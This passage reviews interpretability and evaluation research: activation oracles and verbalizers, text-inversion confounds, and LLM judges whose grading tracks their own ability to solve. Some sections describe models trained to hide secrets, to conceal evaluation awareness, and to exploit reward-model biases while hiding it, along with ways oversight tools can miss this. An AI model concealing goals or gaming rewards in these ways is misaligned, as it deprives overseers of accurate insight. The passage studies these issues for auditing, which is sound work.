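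Jiang checked for this by training a new probe after each deletion. In 58 of 60 runs on small networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On one bracket-counting task, the deletion reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe was still perfectly accurate.

A stronger test deletes one probe direction after another until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang compared this with deleting the same number of random directions on two tasks: tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones, and tracking the result of successive reorderings of three objects. Deleting a single probe direction had removed at most 4.9% of accuracy. Repeated deletion removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network design, while random deletions removed at most 4%. The deleted information was apparently essential,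 even though the single-direction test had made it look irrelevant.

In seven of the ten combinations, however, some or all runs reached the limit of 100 deletions before the probes fell to chance. The method also removes only what linear probes can read. In one run on the odd-or-even task, a new probe scored only 51.4% after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task perfectly well. It may have kept the variable in a non-linear form.

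The small drop after deleting two dimensions therefore doesn't show whether Llama uses a carry, because the model could have a second copy of it elsewhere. The maps that changed sums by 7 are better evidence that the original swap was misleading.

### What a causal test still establishes

A successful swap shows that changing certain activations predictably changes the output, which no probe score can show. This holds even when the swap works through a parasite feature. Someone who only wants to steer a model's answers may not care whether the model normally uses that pathway, as long as the control works on new inputs.

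A failed test is also evidence, but only about the kind of map used. Rotations failed on Llama, which is evidence that the model has no representation of the carry that a rotation can isolate. It might still represent the carry in another form.

Researchers who want to show that the target model itself uses a variable need a map that works on new kinds of input, does much worse on an untrained copy of the model, and can't be trained to match algorithms they know the model doesn't use. Suppose a team finds a "lying" variable, and copying its value from an honest run into a dishonest one makes the model tell the truth. The map may only have linked some difference between the two sets of prompts to a direction that makes answers truthful. If the team can train the same kind of map to make that variable control whether the model replies in French, the original swap is weak evidence that the model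 represents its own lying.

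## Language models that describe another model's activations

A verbalizer is a language model that answers questions in words about the activations of another model, the target. Unlike a probe or an alignment map, it starts with general knowledge. This is convenient because a researcher can ask "What is this model planning?" without training a new probe for every question. But the verbalizer can also use that knowledge to give good answers without getting any information from the target. Researchers can't detect this with random labels, so they have to withhold the activations or ask about information found only in the target.

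### From activations to answers

A verbalizer is usually a copy of the target, so the two models represent information in similar ways. A typical run has four steps:

1. Researchers run the target on a text and record its activations at one layer.
2. They write a question for the verbalizer, such as "What is the country's currency?", and add some placeholder tokens.
3. As the verbalizer processes the placeholders, they overwrite its activations there with the target's, or add the target's to them.
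4. The verbalizer writes an answer.

Patchscopes, a 2024 method, needs no training when the two models are copies. Li and colleagues tested it by inserting the activation of a single token into each of the verbalizer's layers in turn, which gave one answer per layer. They counted a question as correct if any of those answers contained the right one. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations. It gives the verbalizer the activations of every token in the text and produces a single answer.

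Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, scaled up this training to about a million examples. Some ask about the instructions a developer gave the target, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest, more than half, ask for the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. They insert activations with the formula

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

where h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, v is the target's activation, and the bars denote length. Rescaling v to the length of h means that activations from any layer arrive at a consistent size.

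### Text inversion

A verbalizer can do well by recovering the prompt from the activations and then answering from its own knowledge. Researchers call this text inversion. An answer reached this way contains no privileged information, meaning facts about the target model that can be learned from its internal states but not from its input text.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. One was the text-only baseline, where Llama 3.1 8B answered without activations. For the other, they trained a copy of the model to reconstruct texts from activations at one layer, using 8.8 million passages, and had an ordinary copy answer from the reconstructions. The accuracies were:

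| Question | Trained verbalizer | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| A food's country | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| A product's company | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| A star's constellation | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The last two columns are almost the same, so the activations contained nearly everything in the text that mattered for these questions. Patchscopes averaged only 38%, even with an attempt at every layer. With Ministral 8B, from another developer, the text-only baseline averaged 68%, the trained verbalizer 61%, and Patchscopes 27%.

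The equal averages don't prove that the trained verbalizer inverted the text. It beat the text-only baseline by 7 and 8 points on the two athlete questions, and both differences were statistically significant. The advantage might come from privileged information, but it might also come from style, because only the first 20 tokens of each answer counted, which penalised the untrained model for being wordy. The safer conclusion is that these questions can't show whether a verbalizer reads anything beyond the prompt.

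### Knowledge planted in one model

To test whether a verbalizer's answers come from the target model's activations or from the verbalizer's own training, researchers need facts that only one of the two models has learned. If only the target has learned a fact, the verbalizer must get it from the activations or guess. A correct answer about a fact that only the verbalizer has learned does not report what the target has learned. Real facts are usually unsuitable because language models learn from much of the same text.

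Li and colleagues therefore invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They trained the target on biographies and interviews of these people, then recorded its activations on questions about them. The verbalizer had never seen the biographies.

In one version of the data, people's attributes fit the stereotypes their names suggest, and the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target, accuracy on the country fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the new target had learned. It was apparently recovering the names and guessing the attributes from them, which could easily pass for reading the attributes when they fit the stereotypes.

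In another version, both the people and their attributes were invented, so stereotypes were no help. Both kinds of verbalizer scored zero. The researchers then trained the verbalizer on the invented facts too, and finally tried this better-informed verbalizer on a target that had never learned them. Averaged over the six attributes, the results were:

| Who knew the facts | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
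|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Target and verbalizer | 24% | 35% |
| Verbalizer only | 27% | 37% |

Accuracy depended on which facts the verbalizer had learned. When it had learned the relevant facts, it scored no lower with a target that hadn't learned them than with one that had. The researchers had limited each attribute to at most ten possible answers when they trained the verbalizer, so some of its correct answers were probably guesses, which, like answers drawn from its own training, are not reports on the target.

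The zeros in the first row are weaker evidence that verbalizers can't read activations than they seem, because a verbalizer had to produce invented words it had never seen, which might be hard even if it could read the activations well. The shuffled data are a fairer test because the answers are ordinary foods and sports, and the trained verbalizer scored between 0% and 8% on them. The facts may also have been hard to extract from these activations. In the experiment where both models knew the facts, a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 25%. Success on planted knowledge is therefore good evidence that a verbalizer reads the activations, but a verbalizer may fail for reasons other than being unable to read them.

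The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly tested question answering, although Li and colleagues report the same trends on some other tasks. Larger verbalizers might read activations better, but they would also contain more knowledge, which would strengthen the text-only baseline.

### Secrets that only the target has

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from an original model, then applied them to copies that had learned something new, so the oracles lacked the planted facts. One test used a remade version of the shuffled data, with 100 invented people. The researchers gave the target a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle about the person's favourite food or sport.

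With three open models, the trained oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The names no longer gave useful clues, so these results are evidence that the oracles read information from the activations. But the target models could answer over 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracles for the open models recovered only a small share of that information. Training may also have taught the oracles to make more plausible guesses. Running a trained oracle without activations would show how much that helped.

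A harder test used models that play a guessing game, in which each model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspected a model's internals.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried giving the oracle the difference between the original and altered models' activations on the same prompt. Subtraction removes much of what the two models share, including the prompt, so there is less text for the oracle to reconstruct. An auditing program given the oracle's answers typically identified the subject of the extra training, such as risky financial advice. The program did about as well with an existing tool for comparing models.

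### Holding the text fixed

If the target in the guessing game gives the hint "It grows on a branch and turns red in autumn", a verbalizer can recover the sentence and guess "leaf" without finding the secret itself. To control for this, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, asked for a hint but replaced the target's reply with a neutral one, such as "I understand", so that the text was the same whatever the secret was. They recorded the activations on those words.

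They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words. Cooperative copies gave hints, while strict copies often refused. An oracle trained on the original model named the word at these rates, which varied with the word and the mix of training data:

| Activations recorded on | Cooperative copies | Strict copies |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to requests for hints | 71–96% | 26–56% |
| Fixed neutral replies | 34–98% | 0–13% |
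| Replies to unrelated questions | 0% | 0% |

The result with the cooperative copies is the clearest evidence that an oracle can read something beyond the text. The words "I understand" don't suggest "moon", and the zeros on unrelated questions show that the oracle wasn't just naming likely secrets. But the result covers only five words and one base model, and it largely disappears with the strict copies, which are closer to a model that is trying to conceal something.

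Linear probes identified each copy's hidden word almost perfectly, even on the fixed replies from strict copies. But the probes' training and test data both included activations from the same 20 altered copies, so a probe could have learned to associate each copy with its word. Comparing the probes with the oracle therefore doesn't show how much the oracle missed.

Bersia and Gaintseva expected an oracle to improve if they trained it on activations from the secret-keeper itself. Instead it got much worse. For cooperative copies trained only on the game, the average rates were:

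| Oracle trained on activations from | Hints | Fixed replies |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 68% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 4% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | Under 1% |

The hidden word was present throughout this training but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it. Removing the effect of the training from six of the oracle's middle layers raised the probability it gave to the word by a factor of 1.5 to 3, so the information was evidently still reaching the oracle. An auditor who adapts an oracle to a suspect model could therefore teach the oracle to overlook the model's secret.

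The middle row also shows why the fixed replies matter. Oracles trained on a copy with a different word still scored 71% with hints, but almost nothing without them. Much of that 71% may have come from the text.

### Tests closer to practical use

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, also held the text fixed, but they asked about something that varied from one problem to another, whereas a planted word is unusually stable. They gave Qwen3-32B mathematics problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning in both conditions. Given the activations from these phrases, the oracle reached the same verdict in both conditions for 53 of the 54, and it never identified the missing fact.

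In another test, the researchers asked oracles why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained. The filter could have removed some answers that the oracles did read from the activations, since information in the text may also be in the activations.

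Oracles did better at detecting an artificial disturbance. The researchers added a "pirate" signal to the target's activations that was too weak to change its writing noticeably. A language model reading the text found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change in the activations.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), a conference paper, also tested whether oracles could identify what Qwen was concealing when it gave censored answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle is itself a version of Qwen and learned the same history. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well on most prompts, and sometimes better. The oracle revealed some censored facts more readily without any activations. Training it to answer questions had apparently weakened its own censorship, so its disclosures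 were poor evidence of what the target model was representing. The paper treats the oracle's own ability as a separate confound from text inversion.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to improve both the training and the tests. For training, they used a language model to split the target's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The researchers also built AObench, a set of tests intended to resist text inversion. With all their changes, the average score, adjusted so that chance is zero, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The largest single gain, from 0.244 to 0.310, came from the new questions.

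A higher AObench score does not necessarily mean a larger uplift, because good guesses may still score well on a test designed to resist text inversion. On one task, the team compared the original oracle with Qwen3-8B reading the full text. Graders scored, on a scale up to 5, explanations of why Qwen3-8B was about to change its reasoning. The oracle averaged 1.26 when given only the last token's activation and 2.10 when given the last 50 tokens' activations. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's.

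Bauer and colleagues also found that some poor results came from the scoring. On a test for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, an oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Its AUC was 0.83, so it usually assigned a higher probability of "Yes" to the sycophantic cases. The scoring of a text-only baseline also needs to allow for badly placed cut-offs, or the oracle's uplift over it will be overstated.

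In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test, while keeping any mention of the test out of its reasoning. They then used an oracle built on the original model to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the reasoning began. The best method of questioning the oracle gave a median AUC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. The same method scored 0.362 with the oracle's training switched off.

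That gap exaggerates the benefit of training. An AUC of 0.362 means the untrained model's scores tend to be the wrong way round, and reversing them would give 0.638. They contained about as much information as the trained model's, although an auditor would need labelled examples to know to reverse them. Without reversal, the untrained model reached 0.580 with the best of 18 methods for it. On one of the four sets, the prompt's first word predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.716 for the oracle.

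### Anthropic's natural language autoencoders

Most verbalizers need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this at Anthropic by training two copies of the target together. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which they measure as

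1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error of always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction of the activations scores 1, and the systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. A high score doesn't guarantee that the description is about the target's thinking, because a description that copied out the prompt could also score well. Some descriptions do quote the prompt. Descriptions are limited to under 500 tokens and many training texts were longer, so they can't reproduce all of a long prompt, but they could still summarise it.

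Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions revealed facts such as a user's occupation, and the results improved during training. They acknowledge that a language model given the full prompt would probably do well on all these tests. They use the tests to compare versions of the system, which is sensible, but the scores don't measure uplift.

There is better evidence on whether a model suspects it is being tested. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned this suspicion more often on safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The verbalizer, the model that writes the descriptions, could produce the same pattern by recovering the prompt from the activations and judging for itself whether it looked like a test. But the researchers also added a direction associated with being tested to the target model's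 activations. Mentions of testing rose on all six sets of prompts they tried, and fell when they subtracted the direction. Because the prompts stayed the same, recovering them doesn't easily explain the change on its own.

Another experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents that the reward models used to train chatbots share certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Programs auditing the model found this root cause of its behavior more often with descriptions of its activations than without them, even when the programs had no access to its training data. Some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study that supposedly found the biases.

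However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned about the study too. It might have recognised a chocolate recipe and supplied the rest from memory. Applying the same verbalizer to activations from the unaltered Haiku would help settle this, because any mention of the study would have to come from the verbalizer. There is some evidence that the activations mattered. Verbalizers trained on a later layer also started with the planted knowledge and often mentioned particular biases, but they didn't mention reward models.

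If an auditor only wants to find out what a model has learned, a description drawn from the verbalizer's memory may be just as useful as one drawn from the target's activations, since that memory is a copy of the target's. Relying on memory becomes a problem if the auditor treats the description as evidence of what the target was computing when it wrote a particular answer.

### When an explanation gives away the answer

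Researchers faced a related problem with written explanations before they had verbalizers. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* whether a model's explanation of its answer helps an observer predict that answer. An explanation such as "Paris, because it is the capital" helps a great deal, but the observer can copy the first word.

Their method first shows the observer the explanation without the question. If the observer can already predict the model's answer, the explanation leaks it. Within the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, they then calculate a gain, which is the observer's accuracy with the question and explanation minus its accuracy with the question alone. The final score gives the two groups equal weight:

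score = ½ × (gain when the explanation leaks) + ½ × (gain when it does not)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the observer's accuracy by 30 points. The other 20 are confusing and lower it by 5 points. The ordinary uplift over all 100 cases is 23 points, but the adjusted score is 12.5. The separate gains are even more informative because they show that the explanations helped only when they leaked the answer.

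Researchers can use the same approach for verbalizers, but the leak is different. If a verbalizer correctly states the target's answer before the target writes it, that may be exactly what a researcher hoped to find in the activations. But the researcher should separate out the cases where an observer could have predicted the answer from the prompt. If a description improves predictions on the remaining cases, where the target does something its prompt doesn't suggest, that is much better evidence that the verbalizer has read the activations.

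## Judges that solve the question in order to grade it

A language model that grades another model's answers can rely on its own knowledge, just as a verbalizer can. A judge given no reference answer may solve each question itself and compare its answer with the one it is grading. Chen and colleagues worked out how well such a judge should grade if it does nothing else.

### The hidden-solver model

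Their model applies to questions with one correct answer out of k possible answers. A multiple-choice question with four options has k = 4, while a free-text question has so many possible answers that k is effectively infinite. The model makes three assumptions:

1. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability c, its competence. The target's answer doesn't influence it.
2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to have chosen any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
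3. The judge scores the target's answer 1 if it matches its own and 0 if it doesn't.

A right answer from the target scores 1 whenever the judge is also right, which happens with probability c. A wrong answer scores 1 only if the judge makes the same mistake. The judge is wrong with probability 1 − c and then picks that particular wrong answer one time in k − 1, so a wrong answer scores 1 with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

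Call these two probabilities t and f, and draw one right and one wrong answer at random. The judge scores the right one higher with probability t(1 − f). The two tie if both score 1 or both score 0. Counting ties as half,

AUC = t(1 − f) + ½[tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)] = ½(1 + t − f)

Putting in the values of t and f gives

AUC = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

Claude Sonnet, the main judge in the study, could solve 62.6% of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. With c = 0.626 and k = 4, the second term is 1.504/6, or 0.251, so the AUC is 0.751. On research mathematics with five options, Sonnet solved only 26.7%. With c = 0.267 and k = 5, the second term is 0.335/8, or 0.042, so the AUC is 0.542.

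For free text the formula becomes (1 + c)/2, because two independent mistakes almost never give the same wrong answer. An equally competent judge therefore has a higher AUC when there are more possible answers. A judge that solves half the questions has an AUC of 0.5 with two options, 0.67 with four, and 0.75 with free text.

### Mistakes that judge and target share

The formula gives an AUC above 0.5 only if c is greater than 1/k, the accuracy of blind guessing. Random variation in the judge's scores pulls the AUC towards 0.5 but doesn't move this threshold.

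Clearing the threshold isn't enough to make a judge useful, because real mistakes are not spread evenly over the wrong answers. A tempting wrong option can attract the judge and the target alike. Let ρ be the probability that the judge's own answer matches the target's when the target is wrong. Then

AUC = ½(1 + c − ρ)

Suppose a question has four options and the judge's competence is 0.4. If its mistakes are evenly spread over the wrong options, ρ is 0.2 and the AUC is 0.6. If ρ is 0.4, the AUC is 0.5 and the grading is useless, even though the judge's competence is well above the threshold of 0.25. If ρ is 0.5, the judge tends to score wrong answers above right ones.

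The threshold is necessary only if the judge and target share mistakes at least as often as they would by chance. A judge with a competence of 0.2 could beat chance on four-option questions if its mistakes rarely matched the target's. But real models tend to share mistakes more often than chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they were from different companies.

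If the agreement rate were 60%, Sonnet's ρ on the science questions would be 0.374 × 0.6, or 0.224, instead of 0.125. Its AUC would fall from 0.751 to 0.701. The threshold for four options would rise from 0.25 to 0.375, because c would have to exceed 0.6(1 − c). This calculation assumes the judge is equally competent on the questions the target gets right and the ones it gets wrong.

Kim and colleagues also graded models by whether their answers matched those of one strong model acting as judge, which is what a hidden solver does. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. The second result is a bad sign for using such a judge to oversee a more capable system.

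The same problem appears when judges write out their reasoning and are free to check answers however they like. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models judge each other's solutions on nine tasks. Better solvers were generally more accurate judges. But they were also more likely than weaker solvers to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. The paper also calculates how much accuracy would improve if a solver kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. The improvement was smallest when a model judged its own work, and shrank as the judge and the solver became more alike.

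Shared mistakes also limit what a panel of judges can add. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

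In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) studied the most dangerous case, where every judge accepts the same falsehood. They changed a number or a name in true statements and asked three small models to accept or reject the altered versions without any reference. All three accepted the same false statement 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent when a number had changed, and 18.1 times as often when a name had. A developer who sends only disagreements to a person for review would miss every false statement that all three models accepted.

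### Judges that only sense difficulty

Shared mistakes lower a judge's AUC, but the AUC can rise when the judge and the target find the same questions hard. Suppose a target answers 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard ones and gets 30 right. Without reading the answers, a judge scores every answer to an easy question 1 and every answer to a hard question 0. Of the 120 right answers, 90 score 1, or 75%. Of the 80 wrong answers, 10 score 1, or 12.5%. The AUC is ½(1 + 0.75 − 0.125), or 0.81, well above the 0.5 expected from random scoring.

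This happens because an ordinary AUC compares right answers to some questions with wrong answers to others. Chen and colleagues remove the problem by having the target answer each question several times and comparing right and wrong answers only within the same question. The judge in the example gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score, so its within-question AUC is 0.5. Adding a fixed amount to all the scores for one question doesn't change this measure. It can only use questions that the target sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so it doesn't measure how well the judge grades questions that the target always gets wrong.

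On factual questions, Sonnet's AUC fell from 0.855 to 0.735 when the researchers compared only answers to the same question. About a third of its apparent advantage over chance had come from differences between questions.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a similar gap in a very different setting. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response with the highest score achieved 21% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

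But a low within-question result doesn't always mean that the judge lacks ability. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied about 67% of the time. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs of responses, Landesberg asked it which one was better. It achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the same responses separately. Some pairs included a deliberately bad response, which inflates both figures, but the difference is still large. The judge could evidently tell many of the tied responses apart.

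### Testing the formula

Chen and colleagues tested the model on answers from Claude Haiku while another program was trying to improve Haiku's performance by rewriting its instructions. The judges scored these answers, but their scores had no effect on the process. Because random variation and shared mistakes both lower the AUC, the researchers treat the formula's result as a ceiling:

| Task | Judge | Competence | Ceiling | Measured AUC |
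|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

The results for mathematics and factual questions are within-question AUCs. Haiku answered each GPQA question only once, so the last two rows give ordinary AUCs, which can be inflated by differences in difficulty between questions.

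Four of the five results are below the ceiling, but this only weakly supports the model, since a judge that gave random scores would also stay below the ceiling in every row. The mathematics result is more interesting because the researchers found grading close to chance, as the model predicts. But that result comes from 210 answers, so its standard error is at least 0.04, which would make it hard to distinguish 0.542 from 0.5.

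On factual questions, Haiku solved more than Sonnet but graded much worse. Haiku was also the model that wrote the answers, so shared mistakes between judge and writer are a likely reason. If shared mistakes explain the whole shortfall from the ceiling, Haiku accepted about 37% of its own wrong answers, and Sonnet accepted about 10% of them.

Haiku's result on GPQA exceeded the ceiling by 0.10. The sample had only 57 wrong answers, but by a rough calculation the standard error of the excess is about 0.04, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A better explanation is that Haiku could tell which questions were hard, especially as a model's sense of difficulty should match its own failures unusually well. Alternatively, seeing an answer with its reasoning may have helped Haiku solve questions it couldn't solve alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that a competence of 0.66 while grading would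 be enough to explain the result, but their formula gives an AUC of only 0.773 at that level. The result would require a competence of 0.69, 15 points above what Haiku managed alone.

The ceiling also depends on how researchers count unfinished answers. Sonnet solved 84.0% of the GPQA questions it finished within the length limit, but 62.6% of all the questions if unfinished ones count as unsolved. Using the higher figure would raise the ceiling from 0.751 to 0.893. Chen and colleagues use the lower one because models tend to reach the limit on questions they can't solve.

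They repeated the measurements with four judges from other developers. Each cell gives the judge's competence, then its ordinary AUC:

| Task | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen-7B | MiMo-7B | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14%, 0.45 | 21%, 0.32 | 11%, 0.57 | 8%, 0.31 |
| Factual questions | 35%, 0.75 | 33%, 0.77 | 42%, 0.67 | 80%, 0.80 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37%, 0.48 | 26%, 0.55 | 42%, 0.47 | 73%, 0.76 |

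As with Sonnet, every judge graded mathematics poorly and factual answers much better. DeepSeek-V4-flash is the clearest case, because it graded well on the two tasks it could do itself and badly on mathematics, which it couldn't. Its 8% score in mathematics may be too low, because it left three quarters of those questions unfinished.

Meeting the threshold is not sufficient. DeepSeek-8B and MiMo-7B both solved well over 25% of the GPQA questions, yet neither graded answers to them better than chance. In mathematics, two judges had AUCs of 0.31 and 0.32, well below chance, although Chen and colleagues describe the whole range as near-random. Those two judges tended to prefer wrong answers, as a judge would if it shared the target's mistakes.

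On factual questions, DeepSeek-8B and Qwen-7B exceeded their ceilings of 0.675 and 0.665. Difficulty could account for this, since it added 0.12 to 0.19 to the AUC on these questions in the main study. A bigger problem is that the AUC barely changes with competence on these questions. Qwen-7B solved 33% and V4-flash 80%, but their AUCs differ by only 0.03. Most of the evidence for the link between competence and AUC therefore comes from comparing tasks, which also differ in the number of possible answers and probably in other ways that affect grading.

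### Does grading require solving?

The hidden-solver model's most important assumption is that the judge works out its own answer, and there is direct evidence that judges often do. *Variation in Verification* used a language model to read the reasoning GPT-4o wrote while grading. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a right answer to a hard problem, its reasoning contained a mistake in its own solution. Judges also recognised fewer right answers as problems got harder, as the model predicts. Lee and colleagues found judges relying on their own knowledge even when it conflicted with a reference answer they had been given.

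Judges may compare a solution's answer with their own, but they are also influenced by its reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B judged solutions to mathematics problems that a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a stronger one, Qwen3-32B, both sometimes got wrong. It rejected 68% of the weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of the stronger model's. If the judge had solved each problem independently and only compared answers, it should have rejected nearly all the wrong solutions from both, since independent mistakes in mathematics rarely produce the same number. The judge may have made the same mistake as the stronger model in some of the 83% it accepted, but the reasoning in the rest probably convinced it. Stronger models' wrong solutions contained fewer contradictions and arithmetic slips, so a reader had fewer visible errors to catch.

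A judge that looks for slips can sometimes find an error without knowing the answer. Chen and colleagues mention checking units, a boundary condition, or one step in a proof. For example, a formula for the height of a falling ball must give the starting height at time zero. A judge can reject a formula that fails this test without deriving the right one.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a general reason to expect grading to be easier than solving: a judge has to assess only one answer, while a solver has to search through many. But anyone with a reliable judge can build a solver by testing possible answers one by one. With four options this takes at most four tests, so a judge that reliably grades multiple-choice answers can also solve the questions. The hidden-solver model is therefore most plausible for multiple choice. There are far too many possible proofs to test this way, so someone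 might grade proofs well without being able to write them.

According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a judge can catch a faulty inference by asking how one step follows from the last, but needs its own knowledge of the subject to catch a false fact. Checking for contradictions needs even less knowledge, since a model that asserts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. However, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this check misses mistakes that several models share and make consistently, because there is no contradiction to find.

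*The Future of Facts* found in experiments with invented facts that a fact can still be easier to verify than to produce, but only within a certain range of exposure to it in training. Lu and colleagues found that judging helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, including Sudoku, where a judge can check a completed grid row by row without solving the puzzle.

A check that is easy to run may still be hard to find. Anyone can confirm a counterexample to a faulty program by running the program on it, but someone first has to find an input that makes the program fail. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gave models incorrect solutions to programming problems and asked them to produce such inputs. The results show that this can be harder for a model than solving the problem correctly. A judge that is given a counterexample therefore has a much easier task than one that has to find its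 own.

Proofs are a good place to look for a difference between the two abilities, because a problem can have many valid proofs and the judge can examine each step. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, gave eleven models 31 problems from doctoral-level mathematics. Each model wrote proofs of its own and graded 91 proofs that experts had already assessed. Four of the models had these scores, in per cent:

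| Model | Success at writing proofs | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 62.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5 | 47.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 95.9 | 32.5 |

Across all eleven models, skill at writing proofs had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the overall grading score, which combines two opposite trends. Better provers were much better at rejecting invalid proofs (0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). GPT-5.5 was often too strict. On a larger set of proofs, 94 of its 95 wrong rejections came from treating minor omissions or choices of notation as serious errors.

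In the study, the ability to find real errors, which matters most in oversight, correlated closely with the ability to write proofs, so the study doesn't show that grading is independent of solving. The weak overall correlation comes from eleven models and a few dozen problems, and it partly reflects how strict each model was. Developers may be able to correct excessive strictness with better instructions, but better instructions aren't enough for a judge that can't see an error.

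A result about programs seems to contradict this. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to judge programs it had written for competition problems. It usually failed to write a correct program for the hardest problems, but its judgments were more accurate on them. They conclude that it could recognise its own mistakes. But a model that nearly always fails on hard problems can judge its programs accurately just by calling them all wrong, which takes only a sense of difficulty. When it judged programs written by people, its accuracy fell steadily as problems got harder. Comparing its verdicts on right and wrong programs for the same problem would show whether it could tell them apart.

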